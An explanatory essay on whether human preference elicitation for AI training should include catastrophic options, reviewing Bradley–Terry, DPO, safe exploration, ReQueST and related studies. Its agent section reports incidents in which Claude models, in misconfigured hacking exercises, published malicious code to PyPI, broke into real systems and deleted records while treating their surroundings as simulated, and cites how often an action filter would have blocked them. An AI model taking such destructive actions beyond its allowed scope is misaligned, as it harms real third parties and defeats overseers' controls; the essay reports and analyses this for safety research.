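# Should preference elicitation ever offer humans catastrophic options to compare?

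## Learning from comparisons, and what counts as a catastrophic option

Preference elicitation means finding out what people want by asking them to choose between options, rank them or rate them. Developers of AI systems depend on it because much of what they want from a system is hard to write down as a rule and hard to demonstrate. Few people could write the ideal reply to a delicate question, and hardly anyone can steer a robot arm joint by joint, but most can look at two attempts and pick the better one. People may not know what they prefer until they see the alternatives. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) describes an earlier experiment in which people thought they wanted a self-driving car to drive the way they do, but turned out to want a more defensive one.

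Developers collect people's choices between two options, often by the thousand, and train the system to do what people would choose. A person or a program has to decide which options to offer. Usually both are tolerable, and whether one should ever be catastrophic is disputed.

### From one comparison to a trained system

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), describes an ordinary comparison from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on chatbot answers. Two models were asked whether they knew who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 said it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking the latest sources. The person preferred GPT-4's answer, and that choice is the only data the comparison yields.

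To learn from it, developers usually assume that every answer has a hidden score, and that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores. This is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $A$ and $B$ are the two answers, $A \succ B$ means the person prefers $A$, and $r(x,A)$ is the score of $A$ as an answer to $x$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the gap between the two scores, $r(x,A) - r(x,B)$, into the probability that the person prefers $A$. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 3 gives 95%, and a gap of 5 gives a little over 99%.

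Nobody observes the scores, so developers fit them. They take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and adjust this reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If it starts by scoring the two presidents equally, it gives the recorded choice a probability of one half, and the adjustment raises Ramaphosa's score and lowers Zuma's. If it had started out confident in Zuma, the adjustment would have been larger. The network computes its scores from features of the text, so the same adjustment also changes the scores of many answers that nobody compared, and all of the reward model's predictions about those answers come from this effect.

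The formula is an assumption that can be checked. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) compared the score gaps of reward models at the AI company Anthropic with how often those models picked the same answer as the human raters. Models fitted only to helpfulness judgments followed the logistic curve very closely. Models fitted to a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness judgments agreed with the raters slightly more often than the curve predicted.

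The formula depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes nothing. A reward model fitted to comparisons can place a deadly option below a clumsy one, but its scale has no zero, so no score marks where the acceptable options stop.

The next step trains the system itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers look for the system that solves

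$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

$\pi$ is the system in training, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, the outer one over prompts and the inner one over the system's answers. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two models give the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Without that penalty, the system tends to produce text unlike anything the raters saw, where the reward model's scores are unreliable and easy to exploit.

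*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) uses the exact solution to this problem. The ideal trained system takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. With $\beta$ at 1, if one answer scores ten points below another, its probability relative to the other falls by a factor of about 22,000. The ideal system can still give any answer the starting model could give, unless that answer's score is minus infinity.

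Rafailov and colleagues then ran the relation backwards. If scores fix the best probabilities, then probabilities reveal score gaps, and developers can skip the reward model altogether. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), adjusts the language model to make this quantity small, averaged over all comparisons:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

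The person chose $y_w$ (the winner) over $y_l$ (the loser), and the other symbols mean what they meant before. Each fraction measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began. Training increases the winner's fraction relative to the loser's, and changes the model most on pairs it currently ranks in the wrong order.

In the basic DPO recipe, both answers are random samples from the starting model, so rare catastrophic answers are usually left out of the comparisons without anyone deciding to exclude them. Suppose a model gives some terrible answer once in a million tries. The first batch of data that Bai and colleagues collected held about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness, or 88,000 answers. A batch of that size would have roughly a one-in-twelve chance of including the terrible answer.

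### When the learner picks its own questions

Bıyık (2022) points out in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* that a comparison shows only which of two robot trajectories a person prefers, and that a robot may need enormous amounts of data to learn anything useful this way. The usual remedy is active preference learning, in which the learner picks the questions it expects to learn most from.

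In an example from Basu and colleagues, a person watches two simulated drives through the same scene and says which is better. The score of a drive is a weighted sum of seven features, including speed, distance from other cars and distance from the edge of the road. The learner starts with a hypothesis space, which is the set of weightings it treats as possible, and assigns each weighting a probability. After every answer, it multiplies each probability by the chance that a person with those weights would have answered that way. It then searches a pool of ready-made questions for the one whose answer should, on average, remove the most probability from the hypothesis space. A learner that asked at random would skip this search and draw any question from the pool.

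Active learners mostly avoid questions whose answer they can already predict, because, as Liu and colleagues show, a comparison with a nearly certain outcome adds almost nothing to the estimate of the scores under the Bradley–Terry model. But some selection rules favor extremes. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models supply candidate answers to each prompt, predicted a score and an uncertainty for every answer, and tested several ways of choosing two for judgment. One of their own rules pairs an answer that looks best with an answer that looks worst. This rule and another new one matched or beat older methods with as little as a sixth of the data, though a large language model, not a person, judged the answers.

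The efficiency gains may not hold in every setting. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reports that random selection is hard to outperform in online DPO, where the model being trained keeps generating new answers. Whether or not it improves efficiency, the selection rule affects which answers people see. If a pool contains one dangerous answer and the reward model has learned to score it low, a rule that pairs the best answer with the worst will tend to show it to the judge.

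### The test for a catastrophic option

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we will not let it happen even once. His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. By extension, an option is catastrophic if a system's designers would not accept it happening even once, however well the system behaved otherwise. In Christiano's own training scheme, a judge labels imagined catastrophes before the system acts.

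Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use "catastrophic" to mean irreparable. They observe that most learning algorithms with formal guarantees assume every mistake is recoverable, so the algorithm can in effect try everything. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) gives the example of a car crash, which driving superbly later cannot make up for. This definition agrees with Christiano's on the cases that matter most. Where they differ, Christiano's seems more useful for deciding what to ask people, because some irreparable losses, such as a wasted afternoon, are too minor to justify designing a training programme to prevent them.

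California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, uses numerical thresholds to define a catastrophic risk from an advanced AI model: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over a billion dollars of property damage, from a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The incident also has to be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition excludes information that anyone could get in much the same form from another source.

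A fixed number suits a statute, but where a designer should draw the line depends on the machine. A motorised leg brace could walk its wearer with a gait that makes them fall. One broken hip is far below 50 casualties, but the brace must never cause one. A car leaving the road at speed is a similar case. A chatbot answer that helps with a mass-casualty weapon, beyond what the person could have found anyway, meets Christiano's test and is also the sort of thing the California law is meant to cover.

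Each of these has milder versions that fail the test. A gait can be tiring, and a car can brake so sharply that the passengers complain. A chatbot can insult its user, or take a side on abortion, which some users will welcome and others resent. Designers want fewer of these, or want to know how many people object, but they can tolerate one more occurrence, so comparisons are a sensible way to learn about them.

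In *ROIAL*, Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020) fitted three non-disabled people with a powered leg exoskeleton and learned which gaits the wearers liked as step length, step duration and pelvis tilt varied. The researchers called the gaits that felt unsafe or uncomfortable the "region of avoidance". They noted that work on safe exploration treats unsafe actions as catastrophic and avoids them completely, and they considered this too conservative for a setting where an occasional bad gait is tolerable. So the region of avoidance is not catastrophic by Christiano's test, though a gait that throws the wearer to the floor would be.

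### Three places to shut catastrophe out

A designer can exclude a catastrophic option from the questions, from the hypothesis space, or from what the trained system does. Excluding it from one of these does not exclude it from the others, though people often talk as if it did.

Li and colleagues' exoskeleton algorithm excludes gaits only from its questions. In each round, it estimates which gaits lie in the region of avoidance and asks only about the rest. It still allows for the possibility that someone might like a skipped gait, and it can ask about that gait again if later answers raise its estimate. An exoskeleton that never asks about the falling gait could still walk that way if its scores for untested gaits were wrong, unless an engineer had separately limited the joints.

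For exclusion from the hypothesis space, go back to the driving simulator. Basu and colleagues made their questions from 19 sets of weights that they judged plausible, after throwing out weights that would, for instance, reward the car for crashing. Every drive on show was the best possible drive under some set of weights, so discarding the crash-loving weights also kept their favourite drives out of the questions. The two exclusions travelled together in that study, but they need not. A designer could strike the same weights from the learner's beliefs and still show people a clip of a car leaving the road. The learner would then have no way to conclude that a person likes leaving the road as such. If someone chose that clip, it would have to put the choice down to error or to some other feature of the drive. And the strike would not keep the car on the tarmac, because a car whose every possible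 weighting favours the road can still slide off it on ice. (With a neural reward model the strike itself is difficult, since nobody can list all the scoring functions a large network could represent.)

Developers can restrict only the chatbot's behaviour. They can let raters see harmful answers, as Bai and colleagues did when they asked people to provoke the model and pick the more harmful of two replies, and they can let the reward model fit whatever scores the data support. A separate filter on the finished system can then refuse any request for help with such a weapon, regardless of the score. Bai and colleagues tried something similar. Their detector for unfamiliar input rejected most strange and harmful requests, and needed few or no harmful examples to do it. Without a filter, protection depends on the scores, which can make an answer rarer but not impossible.

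Hardly anyone disputes that the finished system should avoid catastrophe, but people disagree about whether someone teaching an AI system by comparisons should ever be offered a catastrophic option. One position is that designers should leave such options out and forbid them by other means, because a prohibition this important should not depend on how people happen to answer. The other is that designers should include some, because a learner that has never received a judgment on a catastrophic option can only extrapolate from other judgments to estimate where the danger begins.

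## Options that are carried out, options that are imagined and options that are text

Whether a designer should offer someone a catastrophic option depends on whether the person has to carry it out, watch a simulation of it or read it. Someone being fitted with an exoskeleton has to walk in a gait before judging it. Someone using a driving simulator can watch a car crash without anyone getting hurt. A rater comparing two chatbot answers reads both, so if one is a working recipe for a poison, the rater has the recipe before choosing between them.

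Nobody should carry out a catastrophic option to ask people about it, because doing so would cause the harm the question was meant to prevent. Simulated catastrophes are mostly safe to show, though people may not judge them as they would judge real ones. The danger of a text option depends on whether it describes a harm or helps someone cause it. AI agents are harder to handle, because an agent usually has to act before anyone can compare what it did.

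### Gaits that someone has to walk in

Li and colleagues used the Atalante, an exoskeleton with 12 motorised joints meant for people with complete paraplegia. They allowed 10 step lengths, 7 step durations, and 5 values each for the pelvis's sideways tilt (roll) and forward tilt (pitch), which gives 1,750 gaits. Their algorithm is called ROIAL (Region of Interest Active Learning).

In each trial, the wearer walks in one gait and labels it very bad, bad, neutral or good. The wearer can also say whether the gait was better or worse than the previous one. The region of avoidance consists of the gaits that deserve the label "very bad", meaning the wearer never wants to repeat them. Unlike comparisons alone, the labels tie the scores to a threshold, $b_1$, below which a gait counts as very bad.

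ROIAL estimates a score for each gait and an uncertainty around it, assuming that similar gaits have similar scores. To choose the next trial, it draws 500 gaits at random and keeps only those that satisfy

$$\hat f(a) + \lambda\,\hat\sigma(a) > b_1$$

Here $\hat f(a)$ is the estimated score of gait $a$, $\hat\sigma(a)$ is the standard deviation of that estimate, and $\lambda$ sets how cautious the search is. ROIAL picks the remaining gait whose label and comparison should reveal most about the wearer's scores. This favors gaits for which the wearer's answer is hard to predict but should be easy for the wearer to give.

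Suppose a gait's estimated score is 0.2 below the threshold, with a standard deviation of 1. If $\lambda$ is 0.45, the score plus $\lambda$ standard deviations is 0.25 above the threshold, and the wearer may have to try the gait. If $\lambda$ is −0.45, the result is 0.65 below, and the gait is excluded from the search. In simulations of the cautious setting, predictions within the acceptable region were about as accurate as an unrestricted search's for preferences and slightly more accurate for labels. With people, though, the researchers used 0.45, so a gait that looked bad stayed available as long as its estimate was uncertain enough. They also chose each wearer's first gait at random.

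Each of the three wearers did 40 trials, 30 for learning and 10 for testing the predictions, and did not know when the test began. Most predicted labels fell within one category of the wearer's own label, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. The researchers left out of the test any gait they predicted would be very bad, to spare the wearers, so guessing "neutral" every time would also have been within one category unless the wearer called a gait very bad. All three wearers disliked the smallest pelvis roll and pitch, but they disagreed about step length and duration. The study gives little evidence on whether ROIAL put the edge of the region of avoidance in the right place, which would be hard to test without making people try gaits inside the region.

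Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, applied the same rule to a four-legged robot that had to walk between obstacles. A safety controller corrected the robot's steering, and the researchers tuned four of the controller's settings by asking a person to compare runs and label each one safe or unsafe. Their algorithm, Safety-Aware LineCoSpar, considers the combinations of settings it has already tried and others along a random line through the combination currently rated best. It discards any whose mean score plus $\lambda$ standard deviations falls below the safety threshold. Then it draws a set of scores that fits the answers so far and tries the remaining combination that scores highest.

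The researchers compared this with ordinary LineCoSpar on an artificial scoring function, averaging over 50 simulated runs. The safety rule led to fewer unsafe tries and barely changed the error in the algorithm's estimate of the best settings. Lower values of $\lambda$ reduced unsafe tries further.

So caution had little downside here, but the algorithm still tried some unsafe settings, and its first batch was random. Cosner and colleagues could accept this because, as they say, "unsafe" in their study meant undesirable, not catastrophic. The safety controller kept some margin against disturbances whatever settings the algorithm tried, so the preference learner only had to avoid bad runs within limits that engineers had already built.

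### Finding an edge without crossing it

A learner that may never enter a dangerous region has to work out its edge from the safe side, and for that it needs assumptions that comparisons do not supply. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018), in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, start from a few options already known to be safe. They also assume a limit, $L$, on how quickly safety can change between one option and a similar one. An untried option $x'$ joins the safe set if some option $x$ already in it satisfies

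$$\ell(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h$$

where $\ell(x)$ is a deliberately low estimate of the safety of $x$, $d(x,x')$ is the distance between the two options, and $h$ is the lowest acceptable safety. If an option's safety is at least 5, the minimum is 3, and safety can fall by at most 1 per unit of distance, then everything within two units is safe to try. Each trial can tighten the estimates and push the boundary outwards.

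Sui and colleagues tried this on a tetraplegic patient, stimulating the spinal cord to help the patient grip. Over ten weeks and 564 trials, the algorithm never tried an unsafe stimulation pattern. After about 400 trials, its choices were clearly better than the physicians' best. But this was one patient, and the safety guarantee depends on $L$ and the starting set being correct. If the true rate of change is higher than $L$, the calculation can show a comfortable safety margin where there is none.

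$L$ is hard to estimate in practice, as Sui and colleagues admit, and *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) notes that some popular versions of the method leave $L$ out. In *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback*, Menn, Stenger and Trimpe (2026) tested SafeOpt, an older algorithm of the same family, on artificial problems where they had to guess such settings. Sometimes it got stuck in the safe region where it began, and sometimes the guesses led it to crash. Even with unlimited data, the learner cannot reach a second safe region if unsafe ground separates it from the first.

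Clinicians and engineers therefore tend to set outer limits by hand. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) describes another study of spinal stimulation, which began with 132 trials at typical therapy settings. The researchers allowed only electrode arrangements that made clinical sense, and therapists supervised every trial. In *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (2026), healthy adults chose between levels of ankle assistance, but the peak torque stayed between 8 and 20 newton-metres.

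Menn and colleagues, by contrast, let the crashes happen. Their method records a crashed option as the loser against every option that has not crashed, so one crash yields many comparisons. On artificial problems, it cut crashes from 0.30 to 0.11 per trial when each new option was compared with the best so far, and from 0.18 to 0.12 when both options were new. They also asked three colleagues to tune a small quadcopter's backflips. Each had two or three crashes in 15 trials, and a crash typically added about 50 seconds to a trial. When the delay is that short, crashing is a sensible way to learn. But this work defines a crash as something the system can recover from, so the method is unsuitable for a gait that could break a hip.

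*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) offers another protection, but it does not carry over to catastrophic options. Its learner keeps a running safety budget and falls back on a familiar baseline option when trying something new would be too risky for the budget. The guarantee covers cumulative safety, so a good record can offset a bad round. That is reasonable for gaits that are merely tiring, but Christiano's test for a catastrophe rules it out, since a disastrous fall is not made acceptable by many comfortable walks.

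### Catastrophes that nobody undergoes

A simulated crash injures no one, so designers can show people far worse options than they could carry out. ReQueST, a method that asks people to judge hypothetical behaviour before an agent acts, depends on this. But people might misunderstand what they see, or judge it differently from a real event.

Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, used a rule that searched for the most informative question to ask about drives in a simulator. It produced a choice between a car that repeatedly crashes into another vehicle and a car that leaves the road and starts driving backwards. The answer would have helped to separate the weight a person puts on avoiding collisions from the weight they put on staying in lane. But nobody drives like either car, and the researchers wanted to learn people's particular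 driving styles, so they switched to showing drives that were each the best possible under some plausible set of weights.

The rule that produced this question was supposed to favour easy ones. Bıyık, a co-author of that study, recommends such rules because they select questions whose answers the robot cannot predict but the person can give confidently. In the mathematics, however, "confidently" means only that one option scores well above the other under each set of weights the learner considers. A driver who has never had to choose between repeated collisions and reversing along the verge may have no settled weights.

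Katz and colleagues had fifteen licensed drivers answer 100 of the new questions each, and measured whether an extra feature learned by a neural network improved predictions. They did not test whether realistic options led to better judgments, so using realistic options here is a sensible but untested design decision. Their method also doesn't exclude every crash, because if a set of weights penalizes collisions very little, the best drive under it could still include one.

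Even a sufficiently realistic demonstration can be hard to interpret. In a study in Bıyık's thesis, one participant had trouble working out what the robot's comparisons were about, and wanted to be told which movement was better at avoiding a collision. If people can miss the difference between a near miss and a safe pass, their answers may be a poor measure of how much they mind collisions.

The work of Cosner and colleagues provides slight evidence that preferences can also shift between simulation and reality. After 30 rounds of simulation, the preferred value for one setting, which protects against disturbances, was 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. It was still 0.6 after seven rounds in the laboratory, but after three more on grass outdoors it had fallen to 0.1. This is only one robot, and the change could come from having more data or from noise, so it shouldn't be given much weight. Still,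 the researchers continued until the user was satisfied with the real robot, rather than treating the simulated favourite as final.

These losses probably matter least for the worst options. A person has to feel a gait to judge whether it is tiring or slightly unsteady, but can decide from a one-sentence description that a gait should never throw its wearer down the stairs. A short description can therefore work well for ruling out a clear catastrophe, but it works poorly for finding the point at which an unsteady gait becomes dangerous. To find that point, a learner needs the step lengths and pelvis angles, which a description like "the wearer falls" leaves out.

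### When the text is the hazard

A chatbot's options are text, and sometimes writing one out is enough to create the danger. A rater might compare two answers to a question about nerve agents. One recounts an attack on a railway station and describes the deaths in detail. The other gives a working method for making the agent. The account may upset the rater, but it gives them no new ability. The method is dangerous wherever someone can copy it, including from the rater's screen and the stored dataset. It stays dangerous even if the rater marks it as worse and the trained system never repeats it.

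Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists biological misuse among the harmful activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, so the threat is real. The gruesomeness of a text is a poor guide to how much it would help someone attempting such misuse. A dull paragraph of laboratory procedure can be more dangerous than a horrifying short story. California's law offers a more useful standard because it exempts information that is already available in much the same form, which focuses attention on what the text adds. By that standard, designers can show raters a great deal of frightening material, such as histories of massacres or a warning that a chemical is lethal.

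Researchers could also replace the dangerous answer with a description of it: "This reply gives complete, working instructions for making a nerve agent." Almost anyone can say whether a chatbot should send such a reply. Raters may even judge the description more reliably than the original, since few of them could tell a working synthesis from a useless one.

Training a reward model on that judgment can cause problems, because the model computes its score from the text it is given, and the description has little in common with the instructions. The model might give a low score to any sentence that mentions nerve agents, including a doctor's question about treating a victim, but not to a recipe that never names its product. Developers could avoid this by showing the rater only the description and having a program apply the verdict to the hidden instructions. However, someone would still have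 to generate and store those instructions.

### Agents that have to act before anyone can compare them

An AI agent's options are whole courses of action, which developers usually can't write out in advance because each step depends on what the previous one turned up. To compare two of them, developers have to let the agent carry out both, normally inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment with imitation targets. If the seal fails, an attack that was meant to be simulated could reach real targets.

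An attack that is meant to be simulated can be carried out on real systems by mistake. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, a report Anthropic published in September 2026, examines four incidents in which this happened. An outside partner had built hacking exercises for Claude models, with prompts stating that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Claude Mythos 5 published a package containing malicious code on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a real security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and deleted some of the company's records. These exercises tested the models' abilities and were not comparisons for human raters, but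 a developer who wanted raters to compare two attacks would have to run them in much the same way.

Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents. That seems right, but the models' behaviour was also part of the failure. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gave a first account of three of the four incidents and described them as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to have attacked real targets in the belief that they were part of the simulation. By September, the company had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief, despite considerable evidence against it. Researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, but the model stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous.

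Training in simulations may have contributed. Anthropic trains its models in many simulated environments, and it suggests that this may bias them towards assuming a simulation whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour on the grounds that its surroundings were fake, which they were. Anthropic did not find a definite root cause, so the link to simulated training is only a suspicion. If it is correct, letting agents act out catastrophes in sandboxes so that people can compare the results could make those agents more dangerous whenever a sandbox fails to isolate them from real systems.

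It is also unclear how informative such comparisons would be. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is cautious about what this implies for real systems, and a person comparing two of these runs would have the same difficulty telling whether the worse-looking one came from an agent that would attack a real company or from one that had correctly recognised the simulation.

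Developers who want human judgments on an agent's most dangerous actions could pause the run just before such an action and show people the proposed command. The command is real, but it has not been executed. Anthropic's coding product already has an automatic filter that checks proposed actions before they execute. In the incidents, it would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's. It would have denied only 7% of the actions by an unreleased research model that broke into outside systems, perhaps because the attack looked so much like an ordinary exercise. A person reading the same commands one at a time might well have approved them too.

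## What a learner misses if it is never shown danger

The main argument for showing people dangerous options goes like this:

1. A learner scores new options by generalising from the ones people have already judged.
2. Ordinary behaviour rarely reaches danger, so people who judge only ordinary behaviour will rarely judge anything dangerous.
3. Once the system is in use, it may reach danger anyway.
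4. Designers should therefore look for dangerous options beforehand, get people to label them, and train the learner on the labels.

None of the three premises holds everywhere, and the conclusion also assumes that designers can find the dangers the system will later meet.

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) uses a runaway train to illustrate the problem of generalising. Some people would always divert the train to save more lives. Others would never steer it towards someone who was out of its path. Suppose that in every case the learner has seen, either one track was empty or the train was already heading for the smaller group. Both kinds of people give the same answers in these cases, so the learner cannot distinguish them by seeing more such cases. It has to ask about the unusual case, with five people ahead and one on the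 other track.

A language model has already read about poisonings and car crashes before raters compare any of its answers, and a reward model built from it inherits that knowledge. Bai and colleagues built a detector that rejected most harmful requests after seeing few or no harmful examples, which suggests that this knowledge can help a good deal. So a reward model might give a poison recipe a low score even if no rater has ever seen one. But that score would be an extrapolation, and developers would not know whether it was right until they tested the model on something dangerous.

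### Asking about a trap without falling into it

Reddy and colleagues designed ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization) to ask about rare cases without causing them. It needs a generative model, here a program that can make up stretches of behaviour and predict what each action would lead to. ReQueST searches for a made-up stretch worth asking about, and the user labels each step good, neutral or unsafe. Several neural networks learn to predict these labels, and the designers set the reward for each label in advance. The cycle repeats until the user is satisfied with the predictions, and an agent acts only after that.

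The search looks for the trajectory $\tau$, a sequence of states and actions, that solves

$$\max_{\tau}\; J(\tau) + \lambda \log p_\phi(\tau)$$

$J(\tau)$ is an estimate of how useful asking about the trajectory would be. $p_\phi(\tau)$ is the probability the generative model assigns to it, so the second term favours realistic questions, and $\lambda$ sets how much realism counts. With $\lambda$ at zero, a question can show something that could never happen.

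In each round, ReQueST makes one query with each of four versions of $J$. The examples below come from Car Racing, a simple video game in which leaving the road counts as unsafe.

| Kind of query | What the search looks for | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain | Behaviour whose label the networks disagree about most | Drove to the edge of the road and slowed down |
| Highest predicted reward | Behaviour that scores best, in case the score is wrong | Drove along the road and took a bend |
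| Lowest predicted reward | Behaviour that scores worst, to confirm that it is unsafe | Left the road as quickly as possible |
| Most novel | Behaviour unlike anything the user has labelled | Stood still |

The clearest result came from a much simpler task. An agent on a square map had to reach a goal region near the lower left corner and stay out of a trap near the upper right. During training it started in the lower left, so it could reach the goal without going near the trap. In the test it started in the upper right and had to get around the trap first.

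Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two methods that could ask only about places the agent visited in training. One method sent the agent wherever the current reward model predicted the most reward, and the other moved it at random. ReQueST's reward model learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. The other two methods learned about none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's agent still reached the goal in only about 60% to 80% of attempts, according to a chart in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019).

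A reward model trained only on safe ground can give high scores to places it has no data on. The first examples showed neutral ground in the lower left and good ground a little further up and to the right, inside the goal. The reward model extrapolated that reward would keep rising in that direction, past the goal and towards the far corner. The highest-reward queries landed in that corner, the user labelled them neutral, and the error went away. Later, the lowest-reward queries gathered inside the trap, and the most uncertain ones gathered around the edges of the trap and the goal.

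### How much the danger itself contributed

Reddy and colleagues set up the navigation test so that the other two methods could hardly succeed. They moved the starting point on purpose and switched off the realism term. Each question was about a single jump from the starting corner to any point on the map, including points the agent could not have reached in one move. When they tested the reward model under training conditions, ReQueST did no better than the simpler methods and sometimes did worse. The same was true in an image-recognition task, where the learner could practise on the digits 5 to 9 but was tested on 0 to 4.

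Car Racing is an exception. Training and test races began in the same way, yet ReQueST still did much better. Its total reward peaked near 1,700, while the other methods stayed below 1,000. Reddy and colleagues attribute this mostly to the other methods' queries, which were too similar to one another and rarely showed the car leaving the road. Even when conditions stay the same, a small steering error can expose a driver to a danger that was rare in training.

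Removing each kind of query in turn showed which ones mattered. In Car Racing, dropping the lowest-reward queries hurt performance most. Those queries showed the car driving off the road, which was otherwise rare in the data. In navigation, only dropping the most uncertain queries hurt performance. Random points from across the map also taught the reward model about the trap, though more slowly. The main advantage in navigation was therefore being able to ask about the whole map, and deliberately asking about the worst outcomes added little.

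This is useful but only moderately strong evidence for showing danger. In all of these experiments, a program simulated the user and answered from the true rewards, without the errors a person might make from misunderstanding a clip or getting bored. It also gave category labels rather than comparisons. Reddy and colleagues think comparisons could work instead, but comparisons alone would not show where the boundary between safe and unsafe lies.

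ReQueST also needs data to train its generative model. In Car Racing, the researchers used random driving, which can include trips onto the grass. That doesn't matter in a game, but with a real car it would bring back the danger that ReQueST was meant to avoid. Reddy and colleagues suggest using safe demonstrations or records of past failures, and they point out that one generative model can be reused for many later tasks.

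### Real people at a cliff edge

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, tried ReQueST with paid contractors in place of the simulated user. An agent had to find and eat three apples in a 3D arena, seeing only what was in front of it. Two apples lay in the open, and the third was behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge.

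Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total exploring the arenas while trying not to fall. A neural network, which served as the generative model, learned from their recordings to predict what the agent would see next. Other contractors then spent about ten hours watching short imagined clips and drawing a curve under each to show how well the agent was doing from moment to moment. The first 500 clips came from random actions. The researchers found another 200 by searching for clips with the highest or lowest predicted reward.

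A standard reinforcement learning agent learned to eat all three apples, but even in the best case it fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. The ReQueST agent ate two apples on average, and its training involved 3 to 20 times fewer safety violations. Contractors committed all of those violations by accident while exploring, and Rahtz and colleagues had not tried very hard to prevent them. An agent that moved at random ate one apple on average and fell in about half of its episodes.

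These numbers are evidence against the premise that ordinary behaviour rarely reaches danger. An untrained agent reached it constantly, and it was rare only in the recordings of people who could see the edge and were trying to avoid it. Before adding more dangerous examples for people to compare, a designer should check whose behaviour the existing comparisons contain, since a clumsy system's early attempts may already include plenty.

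However, reaching danger does not always teach a learner that it is dangerous. In another version of the arena, the agent's reward depended on the distance between two red blocks, and touching either block counted as a safety violation. The standard agent pushed the blocks apart, which kept its reward high until the end of the episode, and it barely learned to collect apples. It had plenty of experience of the violation, but it was rewarded for it. ReQueST got its judgments from people watching from outside, and it was the only method that could do the task.

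Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording that contained a safety violation, retrained the generative model, and collected new judgments on the clips it produced. The finished agent was not significantly less safe, which is the most important result for deciding what to show people. The generative model had not been trained on any falls, but the people drawing the curves had instructions to give the lowest score as soon as the agent came too close to the edge, so they could still teach it to stay away from the drop.

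A learner may not need to see the catastrophe if people can judge the steps that lead to it. That would suit an exoskeleton or a car, where there is usually some warning before a fall or a crash. It would not suit an example that Rahtz and colleagues give, a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, because there is almost nothing between holding the cup safely and dropping it. They suggest that practice with plastic cups might carry over, or that a well-trained robot might keep its grip closed. Their method also depends on people recognising danger, which is easy at a cliff edge but much harder when a system is tampering with something out of sight.

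### An adversary that searches for catastrophes

ReQueST picks its questions partly by what the reward model already scores low, so it can overlook a danger that the model does not yet score low. Christiano had proposed a more aggressive search in 2016. Before an agent acts in the world, the search runs it through every possible environment and produces a transcript of what it observed and did in each. An oracle, a judge assumed to be reliable, decides whether each transcript is catastrophic. If one is, it joins the training data with a reward of −1 and the search begins again. The agent starts work only when the search finds no catastrophic transcript.

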